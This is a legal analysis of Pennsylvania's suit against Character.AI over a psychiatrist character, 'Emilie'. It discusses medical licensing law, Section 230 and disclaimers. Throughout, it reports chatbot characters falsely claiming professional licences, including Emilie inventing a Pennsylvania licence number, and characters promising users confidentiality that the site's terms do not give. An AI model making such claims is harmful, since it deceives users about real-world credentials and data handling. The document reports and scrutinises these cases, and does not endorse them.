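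Even hands-on care does not always count as practising medicine. Diane Goslin, a midwife without a state licence, did prenatal checkups, helped with home births, examined newborns and sometimes did Pap tests. The State Board of Medicine decided that she had practised medicine and fined her $10,000, plus $1,000 for unlicensed midwifery. In *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (2008), the Commonwealth Court reversed both penalties. Judge Friedman reasoned that if midwifery were medicine, every licensed nurse-midwife in the state would be breaking the law. Two of the seven judges dissented on this point. Judge Smith-Ribner argued that Goslin was diagnosing when she decided which pregnancies were normal and when to call a doctor, and that the court should have deferred to the Board. A third judge agreed only with the result, so four judges supported Friedman's reasoning.

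The company may cite this decision as proof that the court reads "medicine and surgery" narrowly, but it would be weak support for that claim. The reasoning depended on the Act's separate licence for nurse-midwives, and there is no separate licence for psychiatry.

The decision is more useful as a contrast, because Goslin did a great deal for her patients without claiming to be a doctor, while Emilie claimed a full medical licence but did very little for its supposed patient. The parties agreed that Goslin told people she was not a licensed nurse-midwife, and the Board itself found that she had not held herself out as authorised to practise medicine.

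A more basic objection is that none of this counts as practising medicine. Newsday (2026) carried an Associated Press report on whether AI can practise medicine at all or is only "regurgitating material on the internet". Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the agency that the suit raises this as a new question. The objection seems weak when a model applies general information to one person's symptoms, since a human doctor's knowledge also comes largely from other people's work. But the Board doesn't have to win that argument if it can win on holding out, meaning the claim to be licensed.

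### Why holding out is easier

To prove holding out, the Board needs to show what Emilie claimed and that the claim was false. It does not need to show that Emilie diagnosed or treated anyone, or that a patient was harmed. § 422.10 also does not mention intent, which helps the Board because it would be difficult to establish what a language model intended.

Pennsylvania's criminal law is more demanding. Under § 4913 of the state's crimes code, reproduced in Justia's *2017 Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes*, a person who falsely pretends to hold a professional licence commits an offence only if they also do something to further the pretence. The penalty is higher if the person intends to impersonate a doctor and gives a patient medical advice, even if the advice does no harm.

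In 2015, after the case of the Philadelphia abortion doctor Kermit Gosnell, legislators raised the maximum penalty for posing as a doctor from two years in prison and a $5,000 fine to five years and $10,000. In the previous five years, Pennsylvania courts had convicted only eight people of lying about a professional licence, none of whom had pretended to be a doctor, according to Transforming Health's *New law comes down on rare crime of posing as doctor* (2015). The petition doesn't invoke this crime, and the facts it alleges would fit it less closely than they fit § 422.10.

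The petition cites no court decisions, although some web articles attribute precedents to it. The decisions that would help the Board most are a century old. In *Commonwealth v. Seibert* (1918), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the conviction of J. A. Seibert, who treated patients in Philadelphia by "neuropathy", manipulating the body to regulate its blood supply. He used no drugs, and his sign read "Dr. J. A. Seibert, Neuropath". He argued that neuropathy was not medicine. Justice Stewart wrote that the licensing law's only purpose was to reserve "the right to invite public confidence" in one's medical skill for people the state had examined. He concluded that Seibert had engaged in "the practice of medicine, that is, he held himself out" as skilled in healing.

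Three years later, the state's Superior Court reached the same conclusion about E. Parker Read, who had sold patent medicines on Philadelphia's South Street for thirty years. Read advertised himself as "Doctor Read, Specialist" and claimed to have cured 32,000 of the worst cases. His doctorate was in philosophy, from a Princeton University in Princeton, Indiana, and he had received it without attending or writing a thesis. In *Commonwealth v. Read* (1921), Judge Orlady wrote that courts had uniformly treated a person who "holds himself out as competent to prescribe" as practising medicine.

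These opinions fit the Board's theory well, because if holding out is a way of practising, it doesn't matter that § 422.38 mentions only practice. But both men had treated people, so the judges did not have to decide whether a false claim alone would have been enough. They were also applying a 1911 law that expressly banned holding oneself forth as a practitioner. In *Commonwealth v. Martindell*, a 1923 case under the same law, prosecutors charged practising, holding out and diagnosing as three separate counts and won a conviction on them. This suggests that lawyers at the time saw holding out as an offence of its own, not only as evidence of practising.

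### The Board's argument step by step

Put together, the Board's argument looks like this:

1. Only a medical doctor licensed by the Board may hold forth as authorised to practise medicine in Pennsylvania.
2. Emilie held forth as authorised to practise medicine there.
3. Emilie's claim was false.
4. Holding forth falsely in this way is "unlawful practice" that a court can stop under § 422.38.
5. The company is responsible for what Emilie did.
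6. The court must therefore order the company to stop.

The ban (step 1) is hard to dispute. Pennsylvania's Secretary of State, Al Schmidt, called the law "clear" on this point in a statement that Duane Morris quoted, and McDermott also reads the Act as a broad ban on holding out. One of the ban's exceptions, *63 Pa. Stat. § 422.20* (1985), lets other health care practitioners use the titles their own licensing laws give them, but it doesn't help the company because a chatbot has no such licence.

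Whether Emilie held forth (step 2) is more contentious. The petition relies on the title "Psychiatrist", which is not among the titles listed in § 422.10 and does not appear in any of the petition's quotations from Emilie. This is a small problem because the list is not exhaustive and includes similar titles, such as "physician" and "doctor of a designated disease". A court would probably accept "Doctor of psychiatry" as close enough.

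The company could also point out that Seibert and Read advertised with public signs, while Emilie claimed to be licensed in a private chat, and only after the investigator asked. But § 422.10 doesn't require a public claim, and anyone who searched for "psychiatry" could find Emilie's description anyway. The company's main objection will be that a fictional character's words are not a real claim. As the law firm Dechert (2026) summarises the argument, users who know they are reading fiction cannot reasonably rely on it. That defence depends largely on the site's disclaimers.

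The falsity of the claim (step 3) should be the easiest part, since the company has no obvious way to contest it.

The step from holding forth to unlawful practice (step 4) has received less attention than it deserves. Section 422.10 bans four kinds of conduct, and practising is only one of them, but the Department's lawyers write that the Act "defined" unauthorised practice as all four. *63 Pa. Stat. § 422.38* (1985) refers to the practice of medicine "as such practice is defined in this act". The company could argue that because legislators listed practising and holding forth separately in § 422.10, they meant only practising when they mentioned only practice in § 422.38.

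Other licensing laws lend this some support. The nursing law has a nearly identical section on injunctions, *63 Pa. Stat. § 225.4* (1985), but its ban also covers people who hold themselves forth as licensed dietitian-nutritionists. The law on osteopathic medicine, as FindLaw reproduces it, also lists holding oneself out as an unlawful act. This suggests that legislators mentioned holding out when they meant to ban it. However, they amended the nursing section in 2002 and may have added the dietitian-nutritionists only then, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of what they meant in 1985.

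The Board can reasonably reply that § 422.10 is headed "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery", as Smith-Ribner's dissent in Goslin's case quotes it. That heading implies that all four kinds of conduct are forms of unauthorised practice. The Board can also reply that judges had treated holding oneself out as a doctor as practising medicine since at least 1918, and that the legislators of 1985 were writing with those decisions in place.

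The reply that depends least on old cases is that Emilie offered to practise. Section 422.38 covers an "attempt to offer to practice", and the character asked the investigator if he wanted to book an assessment, then said it could do the assessment itself. Assessing whether medication would help someone's depression is clearly medical work. Friedman drew a similar distinction in a footnote to Goslin's case. She noted that the Act's civil-penalty clause, which mentions only people who practise, did not let the Board fine someone for holding herself out as a nurse-midwife, but that § 422.38 did make it unlawful to attempt to offer to practise as one.

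That footnote suggests that the court might not treat practising medicine and claiming to be licensed as the same thing, which weakens the petition's argument. But it also points to an alternative argument that the facts in the petition support. The Board would do well to make both arguments.

Even if the Board wins on all of these points, it must still show that the company itself is practising medicine, even though a user wrote the character and a model generated the replies (step 5). Neither Seibert's case nor Read's helps with that, because each man had put up his own sign.

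### Five hard cases

Courts have found people to be practising medicine when they dealt with particular patients. Read felt patients' pulses and looked at their tongues, and Grafton took part in an operation. If the Act covered medical information as such, every publisher of psychiatry textbooks would need a licence. Such a textbook contains far more about diagnosis and treatment than anything Emilie wrote, but it doesn't respond to anybody's symptoms or claim to hold a licence, so it seems safe under both bans.

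An actor who plays a psychiatrist on stage looks like a harder case, because the actor uses a doctor's title in public and, within the play, purports to treat people. But the audience is not meant to trust the actor with its health, and the purpose Stewart described in Seibert's case was to control who may invite such trust. The answer would change if an audience member with chest pains approached the actor afterwards and the actor, still in character, advised her to go home and rest. She would be asking about her own health, even if the advice matched the script.

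Next, suppose a user describes fatigue and low mood to a general chatbot, and it replies that this could be depression. The chatbot doesn't claim to be licensed, so there is no holding out. Whether it is practising medicine is much less clear, because it applies medical knowledge to one person's symptoms, and the definition covers diagnosis "in any manner whatsoever". But a friend who made the same remark would also be diagnosing in some manner, and it would be absurd to ask a court to stop him.

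This case matters more to the AI industry than the others. Duane Morris warns companies that offering diagnostic impressions, recommending treatment or suggesting that a tool is licensed can each create legal risk under existing laws, but only the last is holding out. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in White's test, so a ruling against Character Technologies on holding out alone would probably require little of their developers. A ruling that Emilie practised medicine by bringing up depression could affect nearly every chatbot that answers health questions. A cautious judge would therefore have good reason to decide the case on the licence claim and leave the definition of practising medicine to a later case.

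Suppose a user sets up a hospital drama on Character.AI, and a character in it says "I am a doctor". These words match § 422.10, but the user knows the scene is invented, much as an audience does when an actor plays a doctor on stage. The company's better defence is that the user shares in the pretence, so the line makes no claim about the real world. It isn't enough to say that the character was pretending, because the Act bans purporting to practise, and a person can purport to do something by pretending to do it.

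In the last case, a user describes her own symptoms and asks whether the character is really licensed in Pennsylvania, and the character gives her a licence number. This is the clearest example of holding oneself out as licensed, because a licence number refers to a state record outside the story, and the chatbot could stay in character without giving one.

The conversation with Emilie falls somewhere between a hospital drama and an earnest medical question. The chatbot's description, "You are her patient", reads like the start of a role-play. The investigator asked questions that a real patient might ask, though he too was playing a part. His pretence probably matters little, because the Board doesn't have to show that anyone was injured or fooled.

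### Psychiatrists, psychologists and "therapists"

Emilie's supposed profession determines which licensing law applies. Psychiatrists are physicians who specialise in mental illness, so they need the Board's general medical licence. A separate board licenses those who trained in osteopathic medicine.

Pennsylvania regulates psychologists under a different statute from physicians. It bans unlicensed people from practising psychology, offering to practise it or holding themselves out under any title that includes the words "psychological", "psychologist" or "psychology". Unlike the Medical Practice Act, it puts all of these in one sentence, so a defendant has no gap to exploit. It exempts "simple acts of persuasion or suggestion" and people licensed in other healing arts, so a psychiatrist can offer talking therapy without a second licence.

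The State Board of Psychology has enforced the ban on titles against people whose work was otherwise legal. It fined a licensed social worker named Dezen $1,000 for advertising under "psychologist" in the Pittsburgh Yellow Pages, according to a Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1999) opinion on his appeal. The board accepted that social workers may do work of a psychological nature and objected only to his listing under that heading.

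In other cases against supposed psychologists, the licensing board also decided first and the defendant then appealed. In *Makris v. Bureau of Pro. & Occ. Affairs* (1991), Judge McGinley affirmed the board's finding that James Makris had violated the psychologists' law twice. Another opinion by McGinley (2014) describes an order for Joseph Abraham to pay civil penalties and stop holding himself out as a psychologist until he had a licence. These cases show that it is ordinary for Pennsylvania's regulators to act against holding out. They are imperfect precedents for the suit over Emilie because the psychologists' law bans holding out more plainly than § 422.38 does.

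"Therapist" is an even vaguer term. Social workers, marriage and family therapists and professional counsellors have their own statute and board, and that statute includes psychotherapy among the methods of social work. Someone who claims to be a therapist is therefore not necessarily claiming to be a doctor, so the Medical Practice Act's ban on holding out may not apply.

In Pennsylvania, whether it is legal to give mental health advice without a license depends on what the advice is, who gives it and which title they use. State attorneys general left out these distinctions when they wrote in a December 2025 letter to AI companies that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license", as Newsday reported.

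Even if the Board wins, a ruling about false psychiatrists would not directly cover Character.AI's far more popular "Therapist", which claimed a counselling licence in the Consumer Federation of America's tests. The Department of State could bring a separate case over false counsellors, but it would have to use a different statute with different wording.

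## Whether the company is responsible for what a character says

The Medical Practice Act forbids any "person" to practise medicine without a licence, and the character Emilie is not a legal person. The Board therefore has to show that the company itself broke the Act when its software generated the claim that Emilie was licensed. The company could invoke Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by someone else. That defence would probably fail for the licence number, which the company's own model appears to have made up, but it might cover the character's title, which a user probably wrote.

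### A corporation is a person, but a chatbot is not

Pennsylvania's general definition of "person", as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, includes corporations, partnerships, trusts, foundations and natural persons (human beings). It applies to every statute enacted since September 1937 unless the context clearly indicates otherwise, so it covers the Act of 1985. Legislators amended the definition after 1985, in 1992 and 1994, according to Justia's *2010 Pennsylvania Code* (2010). But the earlier wording probably included corporations too, since they are the standard example of a legal person that isn't human.

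Software is not on the list. The word "includes" leaves some room for additions, but a chatbot has little in common with the listed entities, which can hold property and answer a lawsuit in some form. A court could not enforce an order against Emilie because there would be nobody to punish for violating it.

The company could argue that "person" must mean a human being in this Act, because only human beings can become doctors. The state's general definitions describe a "doctor of medicine" as a licensed individual, and an individual as a natural person. Under the Act, the court must also stop a defendant from practising "unless and until he has been duly licensed", and a software company can't get a medical licence. This argument seems weak, because a ban on everyone except doctors naturally covers those who could never become doctors. On the company's reading, someone could run a fake clinic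 through a corporation, and the Board could pursue only the staff.

The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* against Character Technologies also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Pennsylvania chose not to sue the founders, so its case depends on attributing Emilie's words to the company.

### "Allowing" a character or "using" a system

The Pennsylvania Department of State describes the company's role in two ways. In paragraph 16 of the petition, it says the company practises medicine "by allowing" a character to talk with the public "while the character holds itself out as a licensed medical doctor". On this description, the character is the impostor and the company is at fault for tolerating it. In paragraph 33, the department says the company practises medicine "through the use of its artificial intelligence system", which makes the company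 itself the impostor and the character its instrument.

The word "allowing" in paragraph 16 creates problems for the Board. None of the provisions the Department quotes bans allowing anything. If Emilie is not a person, no person has held themselves out as a doctor, and the company can hardly have allowed a violation that nobody committed. "Allowing" also makes the company sound like a host of other people's material, the kind of business Section 230 protects.

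Paragraph 33 is more promising. Someone who puts up a false sign or plays a false recording can be responsible for it even though the sign or recording isn't a person. The comparison is imperfect because probably nobody at Character Technologies chose Emilie's words, as the owner of a sign would. In a footnote, the Department describes a trained model as a network that "generates content autonomously". That helps the Department argue that users don't write the replies, but the company could use the same phrase to argue that it doesn't write them either. If a court accepted both arguments, the false licence claim would have no author, and any business could escape the licensing law by automating its false claims. A judge seems unlikely to accept that.

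A federal judge criticized a similar argument in *Bouck v. Meta*. Victims of an investment scam said Meta should have noticed fraudulent ads on Facebook, and Meta replied that software had reviewed them. The judge called this reply "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the judge had dealt superficially with the hard question of when a machine "knows" something (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The Board may be able to avoid that question because the Act's ban on unlicensed practice does not mention knowledge or intent.

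Another gap in the Board's case is that, even if Emilie's words count as the company's, Emilie never claimed that *Character Technologies* had a licence. Paragraphs 35 and 36 refer to "holding oneself out" without specifying who did so. The company could argue that the ban covers only those who claim to be authorised themselves. The Board could reply that Emilie does not exist apart from the company's service, so "I actually am licensed in PA" can only describe what the company is offering. That reply seems reasonable, but the petition doesn't spell out this step. The argument that Emilie offered to practise doesn't need it, because the company's system would have carried out the assessment Emilie offered.

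### Three contributors to one sentence

At least three parties contributed to Emilie's statement that "my PA license number is PS306189". Whoever created the character wrote "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator asked whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania. The company's model then generated the reply.

The sentence would probably not exist without the creator, the investigator and the model, so causation alone can't settle who is responsible. It is more useful to ask who supplied the part that makes the sentence unlawful. The creator's seven-word description doesn't mention a licence, and the investigator only asked a question. As far as the petition shows, the false licence number came from the model.

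The company also had the most control over the reply. Jordan Cohen, a health care lawyer not involved in the case, pointed out in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* that companies can fine-tune their chatbots and write system prompts, which are standing instructions that guide a model's output. He concluded that "it's not just a case of someone posting an article on a server". Emilie's creator could have influenced that one character, but only the company could have trained its model never to invent a licence number for any character.

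Two older businesses illustrate the difference. A phone company does not practise medicine when a fake doctor makes calls on its lines. But suppose a customer asks an answering service to have its staff play a psychiatrist, and an operator makes up a licence number for a caller. The customer started the pretence, but the service's own operator invented the claim. Character.AI resembles the phone company when it displays a description that a user wrote, and the answering service when its model replies. (The comparison is imperfect, because employers are often legally responsible for what their staff say on the job, and it is less settled how far this carries over to software.)

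Randi Seigel, a partner at the law firm Manatt, said that the AI tool isn't pretending to practise medicine, and that a user-generated character is offering itself as a health care provider, as Payne reported in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (2026). For her, this raises the question of how far a developer must police what its users do. Her concern is fair for character descriptions, because users have written millions of them and the company would struggle to check each one. It is less convincing for the licence number, because the company would be policing its own model rather than its users.

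### Who created Emilie?

Dechert and Duane Morris call Emilie "user-created". They are probably right, because users have created over 18 million characters, but Pennsylvania does not say in its petition who created this one. In its announcement, the state says only that the platform lets users create characters that can present themselves as professionals.

The answer could matter a great deal:

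- If one of the company's employees created Emilie, the company supplied both the title and the replies. Section 230 would be of almost no use to it.
- If a user wrote the short description and nothing else, the title came from the user and the licence claim came from the model. This seems the most likely case, and it leaves Section 230 in dispute.
- If a user also wrote that Emilie had a Pennsylvania licence, or even supplied the number, then the model was repeating someone else's false claim. This would be the best case for the company.

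Most characters in Lee and Joseph's data had nothing in the fields where such details would go, and it would be odd for a creator to write in a Pennsylvania licence for a psychiatrist with a British career. The company presumably has Emilie's full text and the creator's account details, so it could quickly establish where the licence number came from. If those records showed that a user had made it up, the company would probably mention that early on.

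### What Section 230 requires

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information provided by "another information content provider". Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, explains that an information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The law overrides conflicting state law and has no exception for medical boards. To use it here, Character Technologies would have to establish three things:

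1. **It provides an interactive computer service.** This should be easy, since Character.AI is a website and an app that many people use at once.
2. **The Board's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.** Holding out consists of words, so holding the company liable for Emilie's licence claim looks a lot like treating it as the speaker. The Board could reply that it is enforcing a duty to have a licence, which has nothing to do with publishing. That reply works better for the allegation that the company practised medicine than for the allegation about the number.
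3. **Someone else provided the information.** Most of the dispute would be about this. Because partial responsibility is enough to make the company a content provider, it could lose its protection even if Emilie's creator was also responsible.

Many plaintiffs have avoided the second and third points by suing over how a chatbot works instead of what it wrote. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that claims about design, safety features or a duty of care have often gone ahead without a ruling on Section 230. The Board does not allege in its petition that the company designed the model badly or left out a safeguard, so the Board is more exposed to the Section 230 defence than those plaintiffs were.

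### Do users or the model provide the words?

The argument for protecting Character.AI is that it gives everyone the same neutral tool and users decide what to do with it. Courts have accepted this argument for older services. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, protected a social network whose recommendations and notifications helped users communicate. In a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the same court refused to protect a questionnaire that required discriminatory answers, but it protected the site's "Additional Comments" box because the site hadn't told users what to write there. The empty field where Character.AI users describe a character looks much like that box.

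Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think the same logic should cover generated text. They argue that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Character.AI could make this argument about its model, which plays whatever role a user describes.

This argument is flawed because the comments box displayed what users had typed, while Character.AI's model writes new sentences. Villanueva considers a Fourth Circuit decision, *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a better guide to generated answers. The defendant had taken public records from others but allegedly introduced the errors through its own processing, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar the claims. The court also required judges to look at each claim and each piece of information separately.

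If the Commonwealth Court took that approach, it might treat paragraphs 35 and 36 of the petition differently. Paragraph 35 concerns the use of a psychiatrist's title, which a user probably supplied, so Section 230 might protect the company from liability for displaying it. Paragraph 36 concerns the false licence number, which the model probably supplied, so the company would be responsible for it. That result would be acceptable to the Board because the number is its clearest evidence.

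Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees that Section 230 does not protect AI companies for what their chatbots write. A legislator's later opinion does not bind a court, but the law's phrase "in whole or in part" supports his reading. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from the law's protection. Character.AI could argue that the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already excluded generative AI. The bill is weak evidence for that argument, because legislators also propose bills to remove doubt.

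### Rulings on generative AI

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot says in character. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) called the law's application to recent generative AI products "an issue of first impression", meaning there is no precedent to follow.

The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which Judge Richard Seeborg issued in the federal court for northern California on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to produce ads for a scheme involving Chinese penny stocks. Seeborg imagined a scammer asking for an ad that promised enormous weekly returns, and the tool adding the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He reasoned that the scammers had inspired that language but had not come up with it, so "it was all Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

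On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. He wrote that Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

Together, the two rulings suggest how a judge might treat Emilie. Character.AI did roughly what Meta did in *Suddeth* when it listed the character among its search results for "psychiatry", and when its model made up the licence number, the company did what Meta allegedly did in *Bouck*. The Board's position is a little stronger than that of the *Bouck* plaintiffs, because the scammers in that case asked for deceptive ads, while nothing in the petition suggests that Emilie's creator asked for a false licence number.

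*Bouck* also bears on the difference between "allowing" and "using". Baran and colleagues note that Seeborg could have treated Meta as only a contributor to the scammers' ads, as another judge of the same court did in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), but he went further and accepted that Meta might have created the ads' language itself. They argue that this matters because a creator can be directly liable for some violations without knowing about the wrongdoing, while a contributor is usually liable only if it knew. The Board would therefore do better to argue that the company created Emilie's claim, which fits paragraph 33, than that it allowed the claim.

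*Bouck* carries limited weight, though, because Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind a Pennsylvania court. In June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it, and in July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Goldman points out that the plaintiffs' argument that Meta helped make the false statements, which had defeated the Section 230 defense, also brought the case under the securities law. The Board faces a milder version of this problem, because the more firmly it insists that Emilie's words are the company's own, the more easily the company can claim First Amendment protection for them.

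Appeals courts disagree about whether the law protects algorithms that choose which content to show people. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, decided that the law did not protect TikTok for recommending a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in July 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel. The Third Circuit's decisions don't bind Pennsylvania's state courts, but the Board could still cite *Anderson* to argue that the law doesn't protect even Character.AI's presentation of user-written characters. *Anderson* fits the facts only loosely, since the investigator found Emilie by searching for "psychiatry" and not through a personalised feed.

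Courts have ruled in other chatbot cases without relying on Section 230. In May 2025, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law in ruling for OpenAI on a claim that ChatGPT had defamed someone. That month, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit to proceed against Character Technologies over a child's conversations with its chatbots. Neither decision establishes that a Section 230 defence would have failed, but they suggest that companies and judges have found other ways to argue about a chatbot's words, even though Section 230 would end a case early if it applied.

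### Has Character.AI raised the defence?

It is unclear whether Character Technologies has invoked Section 230 against Pennsylvania. Cohen predicted in May that it would. Dechert's June account of the company's position mentions only that the characters are fictional and that users see disclaimers.

Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defence in an earlier lawsuit, according to a person interviewed by Fortune (2025), who took this as "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably doesn't work for AI chatbots. That is plausible, but the company may have had another reason, such as preferring a defence it thought was stronger.

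Character.AI's public statements would still fit a Section 230 defence. The company regularly describes its characters as "user-created", and the defence would require it to prove that a user created the information in dispute. For the licence number, it would have to show that a user created the number itself, not only the psychiatrist character that gave it.

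## Whether a disclaimer undoes the claim to be a doctor

Character Technologies has responded publicly to the suit by saying that it tells users its characters are fictional and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. On this view, a character that claims to be a doctor is only playing one. The argument is fairly strong for Emilie's title, "Doctor of psychiatry", but much weaker for the licence number, because Emilie gave it to a user who had asked whether it was licensed in his state.

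### What the company tells users

Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* gives the fullest version of the company's answer. A spokesperson wrote that the user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The spokesperson said the company had taken "robust steps" to make that clear, including "prominent disclaimers in every chat" telling users that they are not talking to a real person and should treat whatever a character says as fiction. Other disclaimers, the spokesperson added, warn users against relying on characters for professional advice.

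The Consumer Federation of America recorded two notices in a January report, for which a researcher tested four therapist characters and one psychiatrist character. One notice sits below the text box in every chat. It begins "This is A.I. and not a real person", continues "Treat everything it says as fiction", and ends with a warning that "what is said should not be relied upon as fact or advice". *AI content treated as fiction disclaimer*, a record from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, shows almost the same words on Character.AI's terms-of-service page on May 7, six days after the Board sued. Those words may be part of the site's interface rather than the contract.

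The other notice appears at the top of chats with therapist and psychiatrist characters. It reads "This is not a real person or licensed professional" and then "Nothing said here is a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis, or treatment." This directly contradicts a claim like Emilie's, but the notice disappears once the user starts messaging. By the time somebody asks a character about its licence, only the general notice remains on the screen.

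The investigator may never have seen the second notice. Futurism reported that the company once told Mashable it added extra language to characters with words like "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names. All five characters in the federation's test had names of that kind, such as "Therapy bot". Emilie's name contains no such word, and "Doctor" appeared only in its description. If the company still chose characters by name in the spring, Emilie's chats may have carried only the general notice. But Robo Rhythms' blog post *Why C.AI Puts Warnings on Some Chatbots* mentions users who saw warnings on Thanos and Mr Darcy as well as Doctor Strange, so the company may have used a broader or inconsistent trigger.

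The company's Community Guidelines also include the rule "Don't seek to receive or provide medical, legal, financial, or tax advice", according to ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition*, which captured them on May 11. The rule puts the duty on users and does not explain how the company enforces it. It could hurt the defence, because it shows that the company expected some people to come for medical advice. The psychiatrist chatbot in the Consumer Federation of America's test had 4.8 million interactions in January, about a hundred times Emilie's count in April, and its public description read "I can provide a diagnosis".

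### The defence as an argument

Dechert describes the company's position as an argument about reliance. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The company tells users that everything a character says is fiction.
2. A person who knows this cannot reasonably take a character's claim to be a doctor as real.
3. So neither the character nor the company held anything out.

The company does tell users this (step 1), at least in the general notice. It is less certain that the message reaches them, and the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition doesn't mention disclaimers, so it doesn't help settle the question. A plaintiff has no duty to make the defendant's case, and the omission gives the Board a small procedural advantage. When a defendant asks a Pennsylvania court to dismiss a case at the start, the judges normally consider only the facts in the petition, so the company probably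 couldn't rely on a disclaimer until it could present evidence of what Emilie's page looked like.

Several law firms doubt that the defence will succeed. Alston & Bird (2026) think it "may struggle against the weight of the complaint's allegations". In *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), Troutman Pepper Locke infers from the suit that regulators may look past standard warnings to what users experience. That is a sensible warning for the firm's clients, but Pennsylvania's decision to sue despite the disclaimers shows only the state's view of them, and a court could disagree.

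### Does anyone have to believe the claim?

People who sue for damages for fraud usually have to prove that they relied on the false statement. The Board is not suing for fraud, and neither § 422.10 nor § 422.38 of the Medical Practice Act mentions belief or reliance. The Act also does not mention disclaimers, unlike a New York bill that would stop chatbot operators from avoiding liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

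There are at least three ways to read the ban on holding out:

- **Only the words count.** Emilie claimed to be licensed, so the Board wins, whatever the notices said. But an actor who plays a doctor would break the law too, which can't be right.
- **Somebody must actually have believed the claim.** The company wins, because the investigator presumably knew he was talking to software. But no undercover investigator is ever deceived, so the Board could act only after it had found a patient who was.
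- **A reasonable person in the user's position would have taken the claim as real.** The notices matter, along with everything else on the screen.

The third reading seems the most sensible. It fits the view in Seibert's case that the licensing law controls who may invite public confidence in their medical skill, since a person can invite confidence without getting it. On this reading, the company could defend itself by arguing that nobody would have understood Emilie to be making a real claim, and the disclaimers are evidence for that. It would not be a defence that nobody relied on Emilie.

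Much then depends on who the reasonable user is. The relevant user may be someone who searches for "psychiatry", picks a character whose description casts them as a patient, and describes feeling sad and empty, even though most people on Character.AI presumably know the characters are invented. Brian Davison, chair of computer science at Lehigh University, said that something obvious to one kind of person may not be obvious to another, and that "there isn't a bright line" (Smith, 2026, *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania’s Character.AI lawsuit a ‘practical’ first step*). He compared the notices to the warning labels on mattresses, which exist because a few people did what everyone else thought obviously unwise. He did not think the company was doing a bad job with its warnings, but he thought it needed to do more.

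The phrase "not a real person" in the general notice also leaves open whether some authority has approved the software to assess patients. The instruction to treat everything as fiction does cover the claimed licence, but users have to infer this.

### A general notice and a specific answer

Suppose a sign in a building says that everything said there is fiction. A visitor describes her symptoms to a man at a desk and asks if he is licensed in Pennsylvania. He says yes and gives her a license number. Few people would think the sign undoes his claim, because she asked to find out whether the sign applied to him. The sign would count for more if the building were a theatre and she had bought a ticket.

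Under American consumer protection law, fine print generally does not correct a misleading main message, because courts look at the overall impression on a reasonable consumer. If an advertisement's headline promises a free phone, the ad is still misleading even if small type discloses a $400 charge. The Board is not suing under consumer protection law, so this rule would not bind the court, but judges could apply the same reasoning.

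They would then have to decide which message is the main one. The company could say it is that the character is fictional, since the notice applies to the whole site and stays on the screen, while the licence number is one line in one chat. That is a fair point, and the notice is unlike a clause that nobody scrolls down to read. But for someone who has just asked about a licence, the reply is surely the main message, and it is also likely to be easier to see. Feder, writing in a law journal, describes a chat with a therapist character in which a small disclaimer came first and a false claim of certification followed in much larger text.

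Emilie's answer also contradicted the notice, as characters on the site often do. On the day Shapiro announced the suit, Smith tried a character called "Medical professional", which said it was a "trained, licensed mental health professional". The complaint by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes the start of a chat in which a therapist character, without being asked, introduced itself as a licensed counsellor who had worked in the field since 1999. Characters may also claim to be real, according to Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families.

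Character.AI can reply that its notice covers everything a character says, including any claim to be real or licensed. Characters in novels often make such claims, and readers still understand that the book is fiction.

A Character.AI user, unlike the reader of a novel, can ask a character a question about the real world and get an answer tailored to her, and she has no one else there to ask. In the Consumer Federation of America's test, the researcher asked all five characters whether they would share what they were told. All five promised confidentiality, although the company's terms allow it to distribute and commercialise what users submit. The promise concerned the user's actual data, so anyone who relied on it would have been wrong about something outside the story. A character's claim to hold a state licence also concerns something outside the story.

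The contradiction hurts the company more if the court decides that the model's words are the company's own. The company would then have told the same user, in a standing notice, that nothing in the chat is true and later, in reply to a direct question, that Emilie is licensed. It could hardly blame the user for believing the later statement. If the words were instead attributed to Emilie's creator, the notice would look more like an ordinary warning about what strangers write online.

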